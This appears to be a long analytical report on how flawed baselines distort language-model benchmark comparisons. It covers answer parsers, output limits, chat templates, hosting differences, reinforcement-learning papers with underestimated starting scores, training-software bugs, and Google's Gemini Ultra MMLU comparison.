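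In the earlier question about Earth's core, the right answer is (B) iron. Under this rule, a model that writes "The answer is B. It can't be D, because quartz belongs mostly to the crust" is marked as answering D and loses the point, while a model that writes only "B" gets it. Training a model to be briefer therefore raises its score even if the model has learned nothing, and the wordier baseline keeps losing points for its explanations. In a separate comparison, one base model's reasoning had a median length of 1,010 words, compared with 150 for a fine-tuned version.

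On one test, the rule produced a false gain of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that the gain disappeared once the code read the requested line first, but they do not give the remaining difference.

The answer format also misled them in the other direction. All 12 of their fine-tuned versions scored lower than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3 points, which looked like knowledge lost in training. When they repeated the same 300 questions and allowed only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned versions led by 1.7 points. With so few questions, neither gap is good evidence that fine-tuning changed what the model knew. The letter-only format didn't work well for every task. On logic questions, it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

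Another of their comparisons shows how much of a gap can come from formatting. On Greek mathematics questions, Alibaba's Qwen model scored 92.9% before the Greek training and 83.3% after it. The requested answer line was missing from 3.3% of the base model's responses and 18.2% of the fine-tuned model's. Among responses that contained the line, the scores were 96.0% and 95.8%. Most of the 9.6-point gap therefore seems to come from formatting. The true difference is probably somewhat larger than 0.2 points, because the excluded responses may have been to harder questions.

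Number formats can also cause right answers to be marked wrong. Greek writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500, which the scoring code read as 17.5. This affected only 5 of 1,100 answers in the Greek study. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found the same weakness in a parser for a multilingual mathematics benchmark, where it can lower French and German scores. Checking the parser only in English would not reveal the problem.

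No extraction rule is right for every benchmark. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and ran three parsers over them. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, requiring a number after four hash marks gave 87.9%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. Taking the last number worked well here, presumably because the solution to a mathematics problem usually ends with the result, whereas an explanation of a multiple-choice answer often ends with a rejected option.

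The broadest measurement comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge*, which covered 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. The researchers prompted each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A regex parser, which searches for fixed patterns of characters, extracted the answer, and another rule compared it with the answer key. The researchers then had another AI model judge whether each response was correct. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time, over 3,212 human judgements.

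Besides parse failures, this setup reveals matching errors, in which the parser finds an answer but the scorer compares it incorrectly with the key. For example, a strict comparison may reject "B, iron" when the key contains only "B". The table shows how regex scoring changed some models' accuracy, in percentage points, and their average rank among the 36.

| Model and task | Total change | From parse failures | From matching errors | Change in rank |
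|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B, answers from a passage | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |

Regex scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice questions by almost 24 points, even though the parser nearly always found an answer. Parse failure rates alone would not have revealed the problem. The smaller Qwen-3 4B lost about 3 points on the same tasks, so regex scoring also hid much of the benefit of the larger model. On questions about a passage, Llama-3 70B lost 18 points but still rose in the ranking because many of its rivals lost more.

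The mathematics row illustrates the formula with *r*. Over 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies could not be parsed, but this lowered its score by only 29 points, so fewer than half of the unparsed replies can have been correct. Multiplying the model's true accuracy by the share of readable replies might have given the wrong loss.

The regex parser in these results is itself the baseline for a new grading method that *BERT-as-a-Judge* introduces. The researchers adapted its rules from a widely used harness to suit their prompt and models, but more tuning could probably have prevented some of the matching errors. A plausible parser can cause losses this large, though careful testers may see smaller ones.

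Some rankings change little when the parser improves. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of answers from Korean responses, the new and old rankings had a correlation of 0.99. The paper had deliberately counted unreadable answers as wrong, on the grounds that following the requested format is partly a test of how well a model follows instructions in Korean. That is reasonable if the score is meant to predict how the model will work in software that needs the exact format, but harder to justify if the score is used to claim that one model knows more medicine or mathematics than another.

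### Two repairs to a public leaderboard

The best-known scoring disputes involved the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published by Hugging Face, traced the difference to three implementations of MMLU. The programs used only slightly different prompts, but they had different rules for deciding which answer the model had chosen.

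| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| HELM | The text the model generates, which must be the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and wording together | 48.8 | 52.7 |

The original code compares only the four answer letters, so it can give a model credit even when the model would have written something else. HELM gives no credit in that case, but the two programs gave LLaMA-65B nearly the same score. The leaderboard used the harness, which put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B by 4 points, while the other two programs put LLaMA-65B ahead by 7 or 8.

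Hugging Face pointed out that someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the harness would get a result 15 points below the published score and think the training had failed. The reverse mistake is more tempting, because a developer who tested a new model with the original code and copied LLaMA's score from the leaderboard would have gained a 15-point advantage without improving the model. The harness's maintainers and volunteers changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models.

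A later version of the leaderboard marked some correct mathematics answers wrong. It used 1,324 difficult competition problems, and each reply had to end with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." Five worked examples in the prompt showed this wording, but many models introduced their answers differently, so the parser found nothing. The parser also failed to read some percentages, intervals and matrices, and it did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

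In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this parser with one called Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the gains varied widely. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, which means the old parser had missed about two-thirds of the DeepSeek models' correct answers. These models usually put the answer in a box, a common convention in mathematical typesetting, and the old parser could not read boxed answers.

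The new parser reordered the top 20 in mathematics. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face had started investigating because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers had published.

### Output limits and chat templates

No parser can recover an answer the model never got to write. Verma measured how the output limit affected Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, changing nothing else:

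| Output limit, in tokens | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the replies finished, yet the model scored 51.55%, so at least a tenth of the replies must have stated the right answer before they were cut off. The share of truncated replies is a good warning sign, but it does not measure how many answers were lost.

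The same output limit can lower one model's score much more than another's. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% without its reasoning mode. When Verma switched that mode on and kept the limit, the model used all 256 tokens on its reasoning, never reached an answer section, and scored 8.4%. A tester who set the limit to suit a model that answers directly could easily conclude that a reasoning model was worse at arithmetic.

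Output limits cause the most serious problems when the new method is meant to shorten a model's reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) presents two such methods. Its base model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 62.4% on a set of mathematics tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Versions trained to be concise scored 61.0% and 62.3% while using about 2,000 tokens on average. When the researchers capped the base model at 2,048 tokens, the limit cut off 93.3% of its replies, including nearly all of those on the competition problems, and its score fell to 31.9%. They ran this test to show that their methods did more than truncate the output. If they had used the capped score as their only baseline, they could have reported an accuracy gain of about 30 points, even though the training saved tokens and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

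A missing or incorrect chat template can cause equally large errors. A chat template is a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Developers train chat models on text with these markers, and each model family has its own. Without them, the model may continue the question as if it were a document instead of answering it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions lost significant accuracy when the prompt departed from the structure used in training.

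Omitting the chat template can even reverse a research finding. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examined a claim that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt can improve a model's answers. Without a chat template, adding 14 documents raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.9%. With the template, the same addition lowered it from 67.5% to 35.2%. With the template and a higher output limit, accuracy was 77.7% without the documents and 80.8% with them. Most of the documents' apparent benefit seems to have come from a badly run baseline.

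The template may also control whether a model reasons at all. While preparing a later test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos left out one setting, so the template turned off their model's reasoning by default. Four GPUs ran for four hours, and the answers were saved under a file name that labelled the model as thinking. Nothing crashed, and the results looked plausible. They noticed only because they had rerun a model whose earlier results they knew. The requested answer line was missing from 1.1% of responses, compared with 24% before. The mistake made the model look better at following the format, so a tester who looked only for suspiciously bad results would have missed it.

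### The same model from different hosts

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so many companies offer the same one over the internet. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that these hosts can differ in which variant of the model they run, how much text it can take in, and how fast it runs.

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, through different hosts, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied by host, some more than others. Some hosts rejected requests because they were receiving too many. Others returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the output limit, or applied a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had asked for a higher one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to run properly on this benchmark, and Epoch AI had to exclude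 some hosts because they allowed fewer.

In this experiment Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. For the scores on its own benchmarking site, it normally resolves all errors before publishing. The experiment shows what can happen when a tester leaves errors unresolved. A model with an accuracy of 80% would score 72% if one request in ten failed, or if a parser could not read one reply in ten.

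A setting lost between the user and the model is harder to spot than an error message. Users of gpt-oss can ask for low, medium or high reasoning effort. When Epoch AI used the model on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, the setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who asked for high effort there could have published a "high" score for a model that never received the instruction.

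For agents, the interface can also determine whether a model sees its own earlier reasoning. Soon after releasing its M2 model, the Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) complained that many people were running it incorrectly. M2 reasons between tool calls and is meant to see its earlier reasoning at each new step. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no standard way to send that reasoning back, so many programs dropped it. On Tau², a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers, MiniMax reports a score of 87 with the earlier reasoning kept and 64 with it discarded. The difference was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and only 2.2 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

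Epoch AI describes the 23 points as a difference between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one. But the important difference is whether the reasoning goes back to the model, which MiniMax's modified version of the standard interface also allows. The figures come from MiniMax, which has a commercial reason to recommend its own service, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect is not limited to open models. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

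Testers who run a model on their own machines must choose an inference engine, the software that carries out the model's calculations. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the engine moved one reasoning model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points. Some of the difference came from default settings that a tester could correct, and some from small numerical differences that accumulate as the model writes. Readers often cannot check whether the engine affected a result. Among the papers in the study that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

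Open-weight rivals are the baselines most exposed to these errors. Testers normally reach a closed model through its developer's own service, which already has the right template and a working engine. With an open-weight model, the tester or an outside host has to set these up correctly. A team presenting a new model will usually have done so for its own, since a broken template would have undermined months of its work, but it has less reason to investigate when a rival scores low. Recent models are at particular risk because Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and launch comparisons typically feature the newest rivals.

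Using the rival developer's own service avoids many of these faults, but testers may not want to send private questions there. Epoch AI instead tries to reproduce a model's known scores through an outside host before relying on that host. The Qwen episode on Hugging Face's leaderboard suggests that this check is worthwhile. A tester who finds a rival scoring far below its developer's published figure should read some of the raw replies before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

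## Did gains from reinforcement learning survive correct baselines?

Some gains from reinforcement learning survived. When other researchers retested models trained on problems with checkable answers, many that started from a base model still scored higher than that base model. But the more surprising claims of 2025, such as that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones, look much weaker against a properly tested baseline. So do the gains of several small models whose developers started from a model that could already reason.

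This kind of training needs only problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks each final answer against the key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average solutions and less likely to produce the below-average ones, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds.

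Reinforcement learning often starts from a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The starting model is the natural baseline, as it was for the medical models, but it is easy to test badly because it hasn't yet been trained to mark its final answer clearly or to stop when finished.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

In the 2025 online essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Posts about them on the social network X had drawn from 50,000 to over 500,000 views. One paper trained a model on a single example, and three rewarded a model for its own confidence.

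Chandak and his co-authors compared each paper's score for its starting model with scores from the official releases of Alibaba's Qwen models and from the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below these. In quite a few, even the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model, so better prompts and settings alone could have produced the whole gain.

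The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Qwen's developers used few-shot prompts, while some of the papers may have tested their trained models zero-shot. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about reasoning, though it doesn't measure how much the training changed the model.

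*Spurious Rewards* (2025), the best-known of the seven papers, shows how much a measured gain depends on the starting score. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training on mathematics, using rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points in the version that the essay quotes and by 29.1 in a later one.

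Shao and colleagues reported a score of about 49% for the starting model, but it scored 64.3% in the standardised test. If the trained models' scores are correct, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6. The table applies the same correction to the other rewards in the paper. The last two columns use a starting score rounded to 49%, so they could be off by about half a point.

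| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| A wrong answer | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| The correct answer, one training example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| The requested answer format | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

The original result attracted so much attention because random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. With the corrected baseline, they produce less than half. Even the remaining 6-point gain is uncertain, because on 500 questions it is only about two standard errors if the two scores come from separate tests.

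### Would a better test have raised the trained model too?

A commenter on the essay pointed out a gap in this argument. A better evaluation harness might have added 15 points to every score, before and after training, in which case the original gain would have been about right and only the absolute scores too low. Checking this would require running the starting model and the trained model through the same improved test, which Chandak and colleagues had not done.

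They replied that they agreed in principle but that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the papers had released its trained models. The reader had also found 49% believable because Qwen's own paper gives the base model only 55.4%. But that figure comes from the full MATH benchmark. On MATH-500, two other papers on reinforcement learning, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had put the same model at 64.8% and 63.6%, so the standardised test probably didn't give the model an unusually high score.

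Both sides ended with a narrower conclusion. Chandak and colleagues said they mainly wanted to ask whether training had improved reasoning if different test settings could also raise the score. The reader found that reasonable and took the essay to show that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

Other scores in the standardised test suggest that the objection explains only part of the gap, if any. Adding 15 points to all of Shao and colleagues' scores would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86%, above the 82.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own version trained to follow instructions. It would put the model trained on correct rewards at about 93%. But three released models that other groups had trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning with correct rewards, scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to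 the 78% implied by Shao and colleagues' unadjusted figures. The groups used different training data, so the match could be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if the original test had underestimated the starting model but not the trained one.

Shao and colleagues kept the 21.4-point figure in their February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* and in the version that appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The revised abstract does not mention the essay. It warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and recommends testing new methods on several model families. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other open families. A higher starting score would shrink the gain for Qwen but would not undermine that recommendation.

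### How learning a format can pass for learning to reason

During training, a program called a parser extracts the answer from each solution so that correct ones can be rewarded. If the parser misses a correct answer, the solution gets no reward, so the model gradually learns to write its answers in a format the parser can read. When the final test uses the same kind of parser, this change in format raises the score. A model that answers 64% of questions correctly would score 49% if the parser missed just under a quarter of its correct answers. Training that only fixed the format would then raise the score by 15 points.

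Training with random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though the rewards don't favour readable answers. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it never runs, and under uninformative rewards the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. A base model that already marks its answer correctly most of the time might therefore come to do so nearly always, even with random rewards.

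Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how answer format affects the scores of models that anyone can download. Lyu generated answers with base models and the models trained from them, then scored the same answers in two ways. The first used parsers copied from public code, several of which look for a boxed answer. The second used a single parser that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

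On one question about average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a parser that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the school science benchmark, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that parser and 9.8 with Lyu's. Even 9.8 was too high, because Lyu's parser also failed to recognize the format of some of the base model's answers. With another public parser, which reads letters in the text as well as in boxes, the gain was 1.0 point.

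Four trained models with about 7 billion parameters gained an average of 22.5 points on general-knowledge and science questions when scored with the public parsers. With Lyu's parser, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. Lyu then had other AI models read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them, and the share based on their readings was 77%.

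These percentages don't apply directly to published results. Lyu chose the prompts and used the box-reading parsers on benchmarks where their makers don't use them. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the source of three of the four trained models, used a script that also reads letters in the text, so its published gains may reflect much less format learning. Lyu didn't reproduce that evaluation.

Format also explains less of the gain on mathematics problems than the essay might suggest. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models both boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's parser could read, and the gain from format was close to zero. Missing boxes may still have lowered the starting scores in some of the seven papers, since a different prompt could have led the base model to box fewer answers. By contrast, Chang and colleagues (2026), whom Lyu cites, found that in their own training runs, most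 of the gain on the kind of problem used in training came from learning to satisfy a strict scorer.

The prompt template is another likely cause of low starting scores. Models trained to follow instructions need their chat template, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that scores for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped markedly with the official chat template, and concluded that the starting score in such experiments is probably too low.

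A paper can therefore test the base model and the trained model with the same template and still treat them unequally. The trained model has had hundreds of rounds to adapt to the template, while the base model has had none. In the equation for a reported gap, training reduces the trained model's shortfall under that template, and the paper counts the reduction as an improvement in reasoning. Whether it should count depends on the claim. A model that reliably answers in a chat template is more useful than one that doesn't, but a developer can often get much of the same benefit by changing the prompt.

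### What happened when researchers retested the models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* comes closest to settling the reader's objection, because it retested released models and their starting models on the same test. It first measured how much the same model's scores can change.

Scores on the usual tests are unstable, largely because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random word choices, moved AIME scores by up to 15 points over 20 runs. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation harness and 17.7% with another.

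For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a common starting model, the standard deviation between runs on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points. If two equally good models both varied that much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so one model would lead by 7 points or more by chance about 30% of the time. Researchers who train several versions and report the best one will find such a lead even more often. The first version of the study recommended at least ten runs on tests this small, and a later version recommended thirty.

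For the main comparison, the researchers chose the temperature separately for each model, set output limits long enough for its reasoning, and used a parser that recognises the same mathematical answer written in different ways. They averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, including a few from the later version.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
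|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Nemotron-RR | 48.3 | 33.0 | 91.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B (start)** | 8.0 | 2.3 | 62.8 |
| DAPO | 43.0 | 32.3 | 91.0 |

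DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, and further reinforcement learning often added little. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. STILL-3 and Light-R1 also showed no significant gain over their starting models. DeepScaleR's gains held up, and so did those of FastCuRL and Nemotron-RR in the later version, so an insensitive test probably doesn't explain the other models' results.

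Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model. All three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat it on MATH-500 by at least 12 points, which were statistically significant differences. The gains on AIME were less reliable. LIMR scored 10 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 exam but about 1 point lower on the 2025 exam. The researchers interpreted this pattern as overfitting, meaning that the training had suited the models to the older exam. Each exam has only 30 questions, so some of the difference could also be chance.

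The choice of baseline affects these gains too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than any of the three new models. Their gains over the base model were real, but a user choosing a model for such problems would have had little reason to pick one of them. On AIME 2024, however, all three scored higher than the Instruct version, which got 15.7%.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large gains comes from DAPO, a training method applied to Qwen2.5-32B. It raised the score on AIME 2025 by 30 points. Alibaba had released the base model before that exam, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. On questions outside mathematics, Lyu found that format accounted for only about 2% of the gains measured with public parsers between the base model and the DAPO-trained one. The larger base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. One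 pair of models isn't enough to tell whether model size, the training method or something else made the difference.

Even this careful study had trouble measuring its baselines consistently. Between the two versions, its MATH-500 score for another starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 64.6% to 59.7%, while the score for the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it stayed at 77.9%. The measured gain therefore grew from about 13 points to 18, although neither model had changed. Readers should be as cautious about a correction of a few points to someone else's baseline as they are about the original score.

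### When the surprising results hold

Random rewards do appear to raise Qwen models' scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment with the same setup and also found a clear rise on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama 3.1 gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only slightly, which fits the idea that the base model's gain came partly from learning how to take the test, which the Instruct version could already do. Because the replication used the original setup, it would also repeat any error in the starting score, so it is better evidence that scores rose than of how much they rose.

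The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, sets out three explanations. One is the bias in GRPO that Shao and colleagues describe. Another is leaked test data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that strong models can improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to GRPO's bias, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The studies used different prompts, training settings and models, so their results don't rule out any of the three.

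A more recent experiment suggests that the prompt supplies some of the information missing from the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers think the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then strengthen it. This would be a real change in the model, though a developer might get the same behaviour with a better prompt.

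Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested when such results hold across several models and types of task. They examined inaccurate rewards, as well as claims that one training example can replace a whole dataset and that a model can learn from its wrong solutions alone. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, to judge whether a model was already strong on a task. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%, so it can already reach the answer and mainly has to do so more consistently.

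Many of the surprising results appeared only when the model was already strong on the task in this sense. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the models little, while standard reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked. This explains how a paper could accurately report a result for Qwen on mathematics that doesn't hold elsewhere. It also makes the baseline more important, because a poor test can most easily understate the ability of a model that is already strong on the task.

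### A baseline weakened by two software bugs

In all these cases, the starting model was sound, but the test may have understated its ability. A baseline can also be weak because researchers trained it with faulty software, and then it scores low even on a perfect test.

Many developers train reasoning models in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then improves on the result. Starting in 2025, several groups proposed mixing the two stages and reported that this beat the standard sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to bugs in the software some of these groups used to train the baseline.

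The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a program for training large models. A batch of training examples often doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory, so the software splits it into smaller pieces, works out how each piece should change the model, and adds up the changes before applying them. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the changes from the first piece. If a batch was split into eight pieces, the model learned from one-eighth of it. Training continued without an error message. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected several popular training programs built on it.

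The other bug, in a training program called OpenRLHF, weighted solutions of different lengths incorrectly. The program should have averaged the model's error over all the words in a batch, but it averaged each piece of the batch separately and then averaged the results. If one piece has 100 words with an average error of 2 and another has 900 words with an average error of 1, the correct average is 1.1. The faulty method gives 1.5 because it counts both pieces equally.

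Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same worked solutions. They averaged the results over three training runs and six benchmarks.

| Software used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate program without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

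The agreement between the last two rows is strong evidence that the repairs were right. The new mixed methods ran on the separate program, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered the baseline's score but not theirs. At least one paper, Prefix-RFT, copied its fine-tuning baseline from an earlier paper, so its comparison included the error whether or not it used the faulty software.

After the repairs, the standard two-stage method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with a reported 53.2% for SRFT, the best published mixed method. A version with 50 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still reached 55.6% and used less computation than either of the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran. On science and general-knowledge questions, however, SRFT's reported 62.5% was still higher than the standard method's 59.9%.

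SRFT's own fine-tuning baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate one-tenth of what the other groups had used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it averaged 48.3%. Their better-tuned version averaged 53.8%, which reduced SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. Poor tuning had lowered this baseline's score about as much as the software bugs had lowered the others'.

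On Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected standard method scored 43.7% and the best mixed method scored 21.5%. Earlier groups had given Llama a simplified prompt because they found it couldn't follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning it followed the full prompt without difficulty, so the earlier failures apparently came from poor training rather than a limit of the model.

The size of that 22-point lead is less certain than its direction. Limozin and colleagues took the Llama scores for three of the five mixed methods from papers that used the simplified prompt. They reran the other two, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with their original settings and one training run each, giving them less care than the standard method. On Qwen, their run of LUFFY averaged 46.3%, below the 50.1% its developers had reported. The corrected standard method comfortably beats both figures.

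They also didn't test whether a mixed method could improve a model that had already been fine-tuned correctly, so mixed methods might still be useful as an additional stage. Their results do undermine the published claim that mixing the stages works better than doing them in order, at least for mathematics on these two models.

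## Can rival scores in company launch tables be compared?

Some rival scores can be compared, depending on the benchmark. When a company launches an AI model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals. On a simple question-and-answer benchmark, outside testers have come close to the scores developers published, so copying a rival's score there does little harm. On benchmarks for agents, companies have published scores for the same model that differ by almost 29 points, so a comparison that mixes such scores is of very little use.

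### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

The best-known mismatch dates from December 2023, when Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Google said Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the exam's creators put at 89.8%, and compared its result with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Gemini outscored GPT-4 only under the more complex of two prompting methods. With five solved examples, the method OpenAI had used for GPT-4, Gemini scored 83.7%.

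Google's technical report, *Gemini*, explains how the model scored 90.0%. The model answered each question 32 times, reasoning step by step. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. If not, the model used the single answer it rated most probable without written reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, 24 answers of B would make B the final answer, but a split of 12 B, 11 C and 9 D would mean using the direct answer instead. Google's idea was that written reasoning can lower accuracy on questions where the model's answers vary widely.

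Google also ran GPT-4 this way and chose the agreement threshold separately for each model on validation data. The table gives the scores in percent and the leads calculated from them.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: 32 samples with fallback for Gemini, five examples for GPT-4 | 90.0 | 86.4 | +3.6 |
| Five examples for both | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| One direct answer for both | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
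| 32 samples, no fallback, for both | 85.0 | about 87.3 | about −2.3 |
| 32 samples with fallback for both | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |

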